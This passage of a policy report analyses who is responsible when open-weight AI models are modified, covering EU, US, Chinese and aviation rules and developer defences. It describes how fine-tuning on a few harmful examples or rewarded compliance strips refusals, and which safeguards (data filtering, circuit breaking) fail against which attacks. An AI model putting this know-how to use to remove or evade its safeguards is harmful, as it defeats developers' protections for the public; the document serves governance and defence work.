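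The advice to wait for evidence of harm has a weakness too. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases in which a modifier had caused concrete harm, and they suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. If so, the number of proven cases could stay low while the harm grew. Williams and colleagues recommend investigating whether harmful incidents involved modified models, which would help only if investigators could identify which model was used.

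*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that EU law is still unclear about how big a change must be before the modifier takes on a developer's duties. It describes a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications into substantial and insubstantial ones. System prompts and fine-tuning with minor adjustments would be insubstantial, while fine-tuning with substantial adjustments, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards) would be substantial. The proposal is easy to apply at the extremes, but "minor" is ambiguous for fine-tuning. Training on ten harmful examples is a tiny adjustment by the amount of training but a very large one by its effect on refusals, so a workable distinction would have to take the effect into account.

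Tse and colleagues recommend that modifiers, hosts and deployers each set up internal governance, since the developer's controls do not transfer with the weights. They do not say who should be responsible for a modified model's behaviour. Citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they write that it is "not yet settled" who bears responsibility when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes after release.

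### Gaps and overlaps

Dividing a duty among several parties uses what each of them knows, but it can also lead them to misunderstand one another. These misunderstandings can occur in boundary areas, a concept Leveson takes from Leplat, and in what she calls overlap areas.

A boundary area lies between two processes that have different controllers, and each controller may leave a job to the other, as happened with the broken signal at the steel plant. The loss of the Milstar satellite is a larger example, in which everyone left the test with the actual load tape to someone else. Leveson adds that the activities meant to check the whole system were missing or ineffective, and that any common manager was far from the groups doing the work.

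In an overlap area, two controllers act on the same process or have to cooperate to perform one function, with the risk that their actions conflict. Leplat found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage in the steel industry occurred in areas of shared activity, although such areas were only a small percentage of all activity areas.

Leveson's example of an overlap is an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore, India. The pilot switched off his flight director, a guidance system, and assumed that the co-pilot would do the same. With both off, the aircraft would have controlled its airspeed automatically, as the recommended procedure required. But the co-pilot left his on, so when the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft went into a different descent mode, which contributed to its crash short of the runway. Either setting might have been fine if both pilots had used it.

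To close a gap in responsibility, someone has to take the job. In an overlap, several people already have it, so they need a rule about who decides and a way to learn what the others have done.

### A constructed example: patient triage

In a hypothetical example, a clinic receives hundreds of written messages a day from patients and wants to deal with the most urgent first. Its IT team downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on old messages that nurses have sorted. The fine-tuned model gives each new message an urgency score from 0 to 100 and drafts a reply. An alarm sounds for any score of 60 or more. The clinic is both modifier and deployer, but within the clinic the IT team looks after the model, the nursing manager runs the daily work, and the medical director is in charge of both.

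The table lists six safety constraints and shows who could enforce each one.

| Constraint | Who can set it | Who can act on it | Who can observe it | Who has the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse reads every message within an hour | Nursing manager | Nursing manager | Nursing manager, from the message log | Nursing manager |
| The model never scores a likely stroke or heart attack as routine | Medical director | IT team, by retraining; nurses, by overriding the score | Nurses, when they read the message; the clinic may never hear what happened to the patient | Medical director |
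| The alarm sounds for every emergency | Medical director | IT team, by changing the scores; nursing manager, by changing the threshold | Both, but each sees only their own change | IT team and nursing manager |
| The model deals safely with messages about overdoses | Developer, before release; medical director | Developer, before release; IT team, by retraining; medical director, by rewriting the system prompt | Clinic staff | Developer and medical director |
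| Triage training does not weaken the model's other refusals | Medical director, with information from the developer | IT team | IT team, by testing before and after | Nobody |
| The clinic responds when the developer announces a fault | Medical director | IT team | The developer knows of the fault; the clinic knows that it uses the model | Nobody |

Only the constraint on reading messages is fully under its owner's control, because the nursing manager can set it, act on it and observe whether it holds. The owner of the constraint on strokes and heart attacks gets poor feedback. If the model scores a stroke as routine, a nurse who reads the message in time can correct the score. But if the nurse also misses the stroke and the patient goes to a hospital elsewhere, the medical director may never find out. The clinic could ask nearby hospitals to report such cases.

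The IT team controls the alarm's model and the nursing manager controls its threshold, which creates the same danger as at Bangalore. Suppose the nurses complain about false alarms. The IT team retrains the model, which lowers most scores by about 10 points, and in the same week the nursing manager raises the threshold from 60 to 70. A message about chest pain that used to score 75 now scores 65, so the alarm doesn't go off. With either change alone, the message would still have triggered the alarm, since 75 is above the new threshold and 65 is above the old one. The medical director could prevent this by requiring one person to approve all changes to the model or the threshold.

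The developer and the clinic share responsibility for how the model handles messages about overdoses. The developer trained the model to refuse questions about lethal doses, with the general public in mind. If a parent writes to the clinic that a child has swallowed a dozen tablets and asks whether that could be fatal, the model drafts a refusal when it should raise the alarm. The clinic's IT team could train the model not to refuse, but then it might tell a suicidal patient what dose is lethal. The medical director has to decide how the model should treat each kind of message, because the developer knows nothing about this clinic. A sensible rule would be to send every message that mentions an overdose straight to a nurse, with no drafted reply.

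Nobody at the clinic has the job of checking the model's other refusals. The IT team tests whether the scores agree with the nurses' judgement, which is the project's purpose. The medical director assumes that the developer has dealt with general safety, while the developer assumes that anyone who retrains the model will test it again. As a result, nobody may notice if the retrained model now helps a member of staff write a false prescription. Nobody follows the developer's announcements of faults either, because the nurses think the IT team does and the IT team regards the project as finished.

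The medical director can close both gaps with a short instruction to the IT team, because the two teams share a manager. The clinic and the developer don't, so nobody can order the developer to publish the harmful requests it used in its tests. Without them, the IT team has to guess which requests the model originally refused.

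## How the law treats those who modify a model

The clinic's medical director cannot order the developer to share its safety tests, but a law could. A law could also make the clinic repeat those tests after retraining the model. Legislators would have to decide when someone who changes a model takes on the duties of the company that made it. Some laws base this on how much training the modifier did. Others base it on what the modified model is for, or on whether the change made it less safe.

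### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act recognises that people may fine-tune these models into new ones but, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes, does not specify who must then comply.

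Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) that went into training the original.

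The developer may not have published that number. A modifier who cannot be expected to know it, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

A modifier who becomes a provider must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification and its data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The documentation and representative duties do not apply if the modifier releases the derivative under a free and open-source licence, makes no money from it and publishes the weights with certain information. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

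The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The guidelines leave open who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's own service. They suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the developer keeps the weights, it might count as the modifier even though the customer chose the training data. This would fit the control structure, since the developer can still test the fine-tuned model and shut it down.

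The European Commission treats developers' own updates differently. It regards every version that one provider makes from the same large training run as the same model, because it finds it hard to define which changes matter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's preliminary guidelines would have counted a provider's modified version of its own model as a distinct model if the modification used more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations.

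The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission can also change the one-third test without new legislation, and says it may do so as the technology and the market evolve.

### Compute as a measure of change

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to work out the model's output and about four more to work out the gradient. An adapter method such as LoRA needs roughly 4ND, because it does not calculate gradients for the frozen weights.

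Suppose the software firm downloads a 70-billion-parameter model that the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The firm fully fine-tunes the model on 20,000 customer-service conversations of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fallback threshold | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
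| The firm's fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The one-third threshold is 500,000 times the compute of the firm's job, and the fallback threshold is about 8,000 times that compute. Because the fallback is 63 times lower than the one-third threshold in this case, a modifier who could not find out the original model's compute would become a provider after using much less compute than one who could.

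If the number of parameters stays the same, it cancels out of the comparison, and the modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did, whatever the tokens contain. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because a fixed one would be easier to cross with a large model than with a small one trained on the same data.

The test is therefore almost useless for detecting the loss of safeguards. Ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If each example had 500 tokens and the model saw each one five times, the threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model would be 200 million times the compute used by a job of that size. The altered version of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 GPU hours. If each chip had performed 10¹⁵ operations a second continuously, the total would have been about 8 × 10²¹ operations. A third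 of 10²⁵ is still about 400 times that amount.

Some modifications need hardly any compute. Averaging two 70-billion-parameter models takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, which is a third of what it takes to train such a model on a single token. The guidelines also compare each modification with the original model, so a long chain of modifiers could transform a model without any of them crossing the threshold.

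The Commission gives several reasons for setting the threshold so high. It cites EU guidance on products in general, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. It expects a modification above the threshold to involve a lot of data, which makes the copyright duties relevant, and to change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It also wants a criterion that companies can calculate easily. In answers published alongside the guidelines, it adds that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden.

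These reasons justify exempting a bank that trained a chatbot on polite emails from writing technical documentation. Lowering the threshold for ordinary models would do little for safety, because none of the resulting duties requires the modifier to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The software firm would have to publish a summary of its customer-service data, but might not know that its model now helped with fraud.

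The case for a high threshold is weaker where the original model has systemic risk, because the provider's duties then include safety evaluation. The Commission's argument about foreseeability suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That is reasonable for the removal of a model's refusals, which is among the most predictable changes to an open-weight model. But it leaves whoever removes them with no duty under this part of the Act.

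The guidelines may allow a stricter reading, because the underlying criterion is a significant change in the model, including in its systemic risk, and compute is only an indication of such a change. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, says the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. Freshfields, another law firm, suggests asking whether fine-tuning changes the specifications in the model's documentation. Under that approach, removing refusals that the developer had documented could count as a significant change, however little training it took. In its own answers, however, the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold.

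A better rule would keep the compute test for documentation and add a separate trigger for anyone who knowingly removes safeguards, as in the rule Williams and colleagues sketch. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and it is a far worse proxy for whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### Modifying a high-risk system

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are complete products such as a recruitment tool built around a model. It classes some systems as high-risk based on their intended use. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

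Article 25 moves these duties to someone else in three situations:

- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- They make a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements. It is also substantial if it changes the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. The definition contains no compute threshold, so an hour of fine-tuning could qualify if it made a recruitment tool less accurate. Fine-tuning that the provider had planned and assessed might not qualify, even if it took a month.

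This is close to STAMP's test for an incorrect modification, which is whether the system still enforces its constraints. The Act also lets providers of systems that keep learning specify certain changes in advance, and those changes do not count as substantial. They resemble the Type II changes in Diemert and Weber's classification.

A third party can change a system's purpose without training it. Freshfields gives the example of putting a general chatbot into service for a specific high-risk use. The clinic's tool for sorting patient messages may also be high-risk, since the Act lists systems for emergency patient triage. The clinic built the tool from a downloaded model, so it would probably be the provider from the start. If it had adapted a finished chatbot product instead, it would have become the provider under Article 25. Either way, the medical director would have to manage the risks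 of the whole system, including how it handles overdoses.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one, supply sufficient technical documentation, report known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties are similar to Leveson's proposals for maintainers.

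However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Providers have another reason to say this. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises draft Commission guidance from May 2026, under which a system is high-risk if its provider markets it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A single sentence in the instructions could therefore keep the provider out of the high-risk rules and excuse it from helping anyone who ignores that sentence. The clinic would then be required to make the system safe but have no right to the information it needed.

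Most of these rules have yet to take effect. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. Mayer Brown says the Act will apply to operators of systems already in service by then only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A later fine-tune could therefore bring an old system under the rules.

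### Product liability

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm. When harm occurs anyway, product liability law determines who pays. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

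The directive also treats a person as the manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service. The relevant product-safety rules determine whether a modification is substantial. If those rules set no threshold, a substantial modification is one that changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk.

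"Control" means something different here than in STAMP. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes it, or authorises or consents to someone else making it. An open-weight licence usually gives everyone permission to modify the model. A victim could argue that the developer has therefore consented to every derivative and remains liable for them all, even those it cannot observe or change.

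The developer would reply that general permission to modify a model is not consent to a particular dangerous change. This reading seems better, because otherwise the provision on outside modifiers would hardly ever apply to open models. But the text does not rule out the victim's argument, and courts have not yet decided the question.

A modifier who counts as the manufacturer has a defence if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence works well if someone changes a car's seats and the brakes later fail. It is much harder to use for a neural network, because full fine-tuning can change every weight. A modifier could give the original model the same request that led to the dangerous answer. If the original model gives the same answer, the defect was probably there before the modification. This would be difficult to show without a copy of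 the original model.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a derivative for nothing would normally fall under this exclusion. If a company then builds the derivative into a commercial product, the company can be liable for the derivative's defects, but the hobbyist is not. A business does not qualify for the exclusion merely by charging nothing, because supplying software in exchange for personal data, for example, can be commercial.

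The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. If the clinic's tool scores a stroke as routine and the patient is harmed as a result, the patient may have a claim. If someone uses the airline's chatbot to write a scam email and the recipient loses money, the directive gives the recipient no claim for that loss, although other national laws might.

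The directive makes some claims easier to prove. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This helps when harm is hard to trace to a modification, provided the victim can identify someone to sue.

### Models made for abuse

Lawmakers have also begun to ban AI systems built for particular abuses. Two prohibitions that the Omnibus added to Article 5 of the AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material and systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

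A company may not place a system on the EU market if the system is intended to produce this material. It also may not supply a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". A company that retrains an image model for abuse and sells the result is therefore in breach, but the original developer is not automatically in breach if its model was well protected.

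How this applies to small changes is less certain. A user might load an adapter that someone else trained, which takes a few clicks but changes the model's behaviour completely. A developer could call that a significant technical modification because of its effect, while a regulator could call it insignificant because it takes so little effort. Judging significance by effort would make more sense, since the condition is meant to make developers guard against misuse that ordinary people can manage.

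The regulation's preamble lists refusal training among the measures a provider could use. Under the preamble, providers should also respond to reports that people have got around their safeguards, with measures that are reasonable given how they distribute the system (for example, as an open-source release). A developer that cannot recall its weights might therefore have to do less after release than one that runs its own service, which makes its safeguards before release more important.

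The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. "Adapting" covers fine-tuning, however little compute it uses. Possession covers people who download such a model, even if they have never trained one. The AI Act, by contrast, generally doesn't cover people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

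An offence based on purpose works where a model has no legitimate use. It would be much harder to write one for models that have lost their refusals more generally, because safety researchers use them too. Even testing whether a model can produce child abuse images can be legally risky, and the UK government later proposed a power to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to do it.

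### Laws for the largest developers in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the law.

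The 10²⁶ figure includes later fine-tuning, but only what the developer itself applies to an earlier model. On the most natural reading, the compute used by the original developer does not count toward the total of someone who downloads the model. SB 53 would treat the software firm as a frontier developer only if the firm used over 20 million times as much compute as it did. The anonymous uploader who removes a model's refusals would have no duty under the law.

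New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on the largest developers. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million, an amount that few people who modify a model spend.

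An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with derivatives explicitly. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model with its own developer. Below either threshold, the result would have been a derivative, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties, and to ensure as far as possible that people could trace such harm to the model that caused it.

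The threshold for fine-tuning was 30% of the one for original training, close to the EU's one-third. The bill differed more clearly from the EU's rules below the threshold, where it explicitly gave the original developer a duty concerning small modifications that the EU's rules leave to implication. Critics objected that developers of open-weight models could not control what other people did with them. But the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and its shutdown requirement covered only derivatives under the developer's control.

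Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued, among other things, that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the use of compute counts in SB 53, which he signed a year later.

### Testing the service in China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, sets out risks and recommended measures but is not binding law. The first version, from September 2024, warned that flaws in a foundation model can pass to models that others build by fine-tuning it.

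China's binding rules apply mainly to services. Interim measures in force since August 2023 cover organisations that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not apply to research or internal use that does not involve offering a service to the public.

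Under a 2024 technical standard for testing these services, the model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The provider should also repeat its security assessment after an important update. If a bank fine-tuned a model for its public chatbot in China, the test would therefore apply to the finished service's responses, however few examples the bank had used.

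In this respect, the Chinese test measures the hazard much more directly than a compute threshold does. It also detects a model that has become too cautious. But "safety" in these rules includes political censorship, so a high score would not show that the chatbot was safe in the sense that matters to a fraud victim. A fixed set of questions can also miss a hidden trigger.

### How aviation approves modifications

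Aviation regulators sort modifications by their effect on the aircraft. In the United States, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects its airworthiness. All other changes are major, and a third party who wants approval for one needs a supplemental type certificate.

The one-third test would be like classifying aircraft modifications by the number of hours mechanics spent on them, which is irrelevant to safety. Drilling a hole in a pressurised fuselage can take a few minutes and may weaken the structure, while a new carpet that meets the fire standards has no effect on safety even though it may take days to fit.

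Aviation rules allow someone other than the original manufacturer to modify an aircraft, even without the manufacturer's approval, so safety is not left solely to the manufacturer. In Europe, a modifier applying for approval can rely on an arrangement with the manufacturer for some of the evidence that the modified aircraft is safe. The manufacturer must then confirm that it has no technical objection and agree to cooperate. Without such an arrangement, the modifier needs enough data of its own.

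American certificates for aircraft modifications typically leave it to the installer to check that a modification is compatible with any others on the same aircraft. Two modifications that are each safe alone may be dangerous together, and the same is true of AI models that are merged. The installer can look up earlier modifications in the aircraft's records, but many modified models on public sites have incomplete histories.

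Aviation regulation also continues after approval. A certificate holder has to report certain failures, and the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, which is an order to inspect or repair every affected aircraft. Operators may not lawfully fly an aircraft that doesn't comply, whereas no one using an open-weight model has to install a correction to it.

Regulators could adopt aviation's distinction between minor and major changes, and define a major change by its effect on a model's safety constraints. They could begin with models used for hazardous tasks, where the modifier is normally a known company. Applying the full aviation procedure to every fine-tune would be absurd, because language models have no agreed equivalent of structural strength that an engineer can calculate, and most derivatives could not cause anything as serious as a plane crash.

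### Anonymous and foreign modifiers

These rules assume different things about what an authority can see, and about whom it can find.

| Rule | What the authority can observe | What it can do about an anonymous or foreign modifier |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | A known provider's documents and model; a private modifier's compute only if someone discloses it | Fine a foreign provider or restrict its access to the EU market; it has to identify an anonymous one first |
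| AI Act, Article 25 | Systems on sale or in use in the EU; later fine-tuning through inspections, complaints and incidents | Act against the company using the system in the EU |
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing in advance; courts see evidence after a claim | Hold an importer or EU representative liable for a foreign manufacturer's product, and in some cases a seller or platform |
| EU and UK rules on abusive image models | Public offers, reports from victims, and (for police) seized devices | Prohibit supply in the EU; prosecute makers, suppliers and possessors under UK law if police can identify and reach them |
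| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large developers' published plans and incident reports | Almost nothing, because ordinary modifiers fall outside the laws |
| China's rules for public services | Filings, test results and the service itself | Have a foreign service blocked; private use stays out of sight |
| Aircraft certification | The aircraft, its registration and its maintenance records | Ground the aircraft, whoever modified it |

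The AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based, a rule reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

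Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers still partly define safety and compliance by their own criteria, which makes their answers hard to compare.

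An anonymous uploader who modifies a model has probably used far too little compute to become a provider. Someone who shares a model as a hobby may also not be placing it on the market, since EU law defines that as supply in the course of a commercial activity. A court can't order an unidentified person to pay compensation. It could order a known foreign modifier to pay, although collecting the money might be difficult.

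Authorities can often find the people who use a modified model more easily than the person who modified it. If the airline uses a derivative from an unknown source, a regulator can test the airline's help page and require it to fix the service under whatever rules apply. The fraudster who runs the same derivative at home offers no public service to test, so police may discover the model only after investigating the fraud. By then, the victims may care less about who uploaded the model than about who defrauded them.

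A rule based on behaviour would be easier to enforce than the one-third test in one respect, because a regulator could test a public derivative without knowing who made it. The weights do not record how much compute produced them, so a regulator cannot tell from the file whether the modifier crossed the threshold. But it can run the model and ask for help with fraud to see whether the derivative has lost its refusals.

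## What the developer can enforce

A regulator can test a derivative only after somebody has made it, but the original developer can act earlier, while it still holds the only copy of the weights. For an open-weight model, nearly all of the developer's control comes from what it does before release. A developer that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers can also act later.

### Filtering the pretraining data

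Refusal training teaches a model to withhold hazardous information. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning that information, by removing hazardous documents from the text used in pretraining, the long first stage of training. If this works, anyone who later removes the refusals gets a model that still lacks the information needed to help with a weapon.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and one without. Their filter has two steps:

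1. A program searches every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the relevant biology. About 92% of pretraining documents contain too few of these words to need a further check.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. The filter removes those that score above a threshold.

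The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that the blocklist flagged.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

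O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. After fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over about 10,000 steps, the models still performed well below the unfiltered model on it. Earlier defences had failed after less than a tenth as much training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge. Filtering therefore suits cases where the modifier means well, because a bank, for example, can't accidentally restore knowledge that the model never had.

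A determined attacker could go further. The longest attack took 17 hours on two GPUs and used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, but they expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good data than paying for computing. The biology test and its accompanying datasets cost over $200,000 to create. Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, leave open whether data is a serious obstacle and point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost only tens of dollars.

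A filter also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When the prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it successfully. Someone could exploit this by connecting the model to a search engine, though they could also use the search engine without the model.

Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. Their explanation is that a model needs specific facts to describe a pathogen but not to be abusive or obedient. If so, no filter could have stopped the airline's chatbot from writing a scam email, because that takes only ordinary English and some knowledge of how people behave.

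Removing only some of the hazardous material from training data may achieve very little. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The two did about equally well on biology, presumably because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents.

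A developer that filters pretraining data may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again, as Casper and colleagues note. It may also have filtered for the wrong hazard. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from later training. During that training, its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. A check on the pretraining data would have shown no difference between the two models.

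### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also train a finished model so that later fine-tuning has trouble undoing its safeguards. Some methods rehearse the attack. Let U(w) measure how badly a model with weights w does at useful work, let a(w) be its weights after an attack a, and let H measure how harmful a model is. The developer looks for weights that minimise

U(w) + λ · mean of H(a(w)) over all attacks a in A,

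where A is the set of attacks it rehearses and λ sets how much it cares about them.

Training with this formula has two weaknesses, and both occur in practice. The attacker can choose an attack outside A, and a large λ reduces the model's useful ability. Casper and colleagues write that each of these methods has used training against only a narrow class of attacks, and that the models that withstand more fine-tuning tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples or more, but outside tests have not confirmed this.

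Related methods are meant to make a model forget something it has learned. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that these methods mostly hide the knowledge, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples can bring it back.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods. Circuit breaking trains adapters that leave the model's activations unchanged on harmless text but turn them perpendicular to their original direction on hazardous text, so that the rest of the model can no longer use them.

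| Attack | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Mostly holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning, then putting the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Using both defences on one model protects against the first three attacks better than either does alone, but not against the last. Ordinary fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, so it is also a poor safeguard when customers mean no harm. For now, a developer that publishes weights should assume that any safeguard it added after pretraining will be gone from some derivatives within days.

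### Testing the worst case

A developer that can't stop people from fine-tuning its model can still test what fine-tuning could produce. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

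Wallace and colleagues first removed the refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell almost to zero and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it for two kinds of misuse:

- **Biology.** The model practised using a web browser and learned from a mixture of public, internal and artificial data. Some of the artificial data consisted of laboratory instructions into which another model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.
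- **Hacking.** The model practised on 264 security puzzles from competitions. It had a browser for these too, so the researchers blocked every website they could find that gave the solutions.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model.

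The training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it failed every exercise on a simulated computer network unless it had hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches.

A developer should not rely only on testing the version it plans to release, because refusals can hide what the model knows. On one test about the stages of making a biological weapon, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts.

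In STAMP terms, the exercise improves the developer's process model. It constrains no one unless the developer is willing to withhold the weights when the result is bad. OpenAI says the findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss, but it also designed the test, chose the risk level and stood to benefit from the release.

The result may also understate the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple, and that a real attacker might do better. An attacker can also wait for better methods and apply them to the same weights. However, Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

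If a developer judges a new model only by comparing it to existing ones, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last, and a long enough series can reach a very dangerous level. The developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison.

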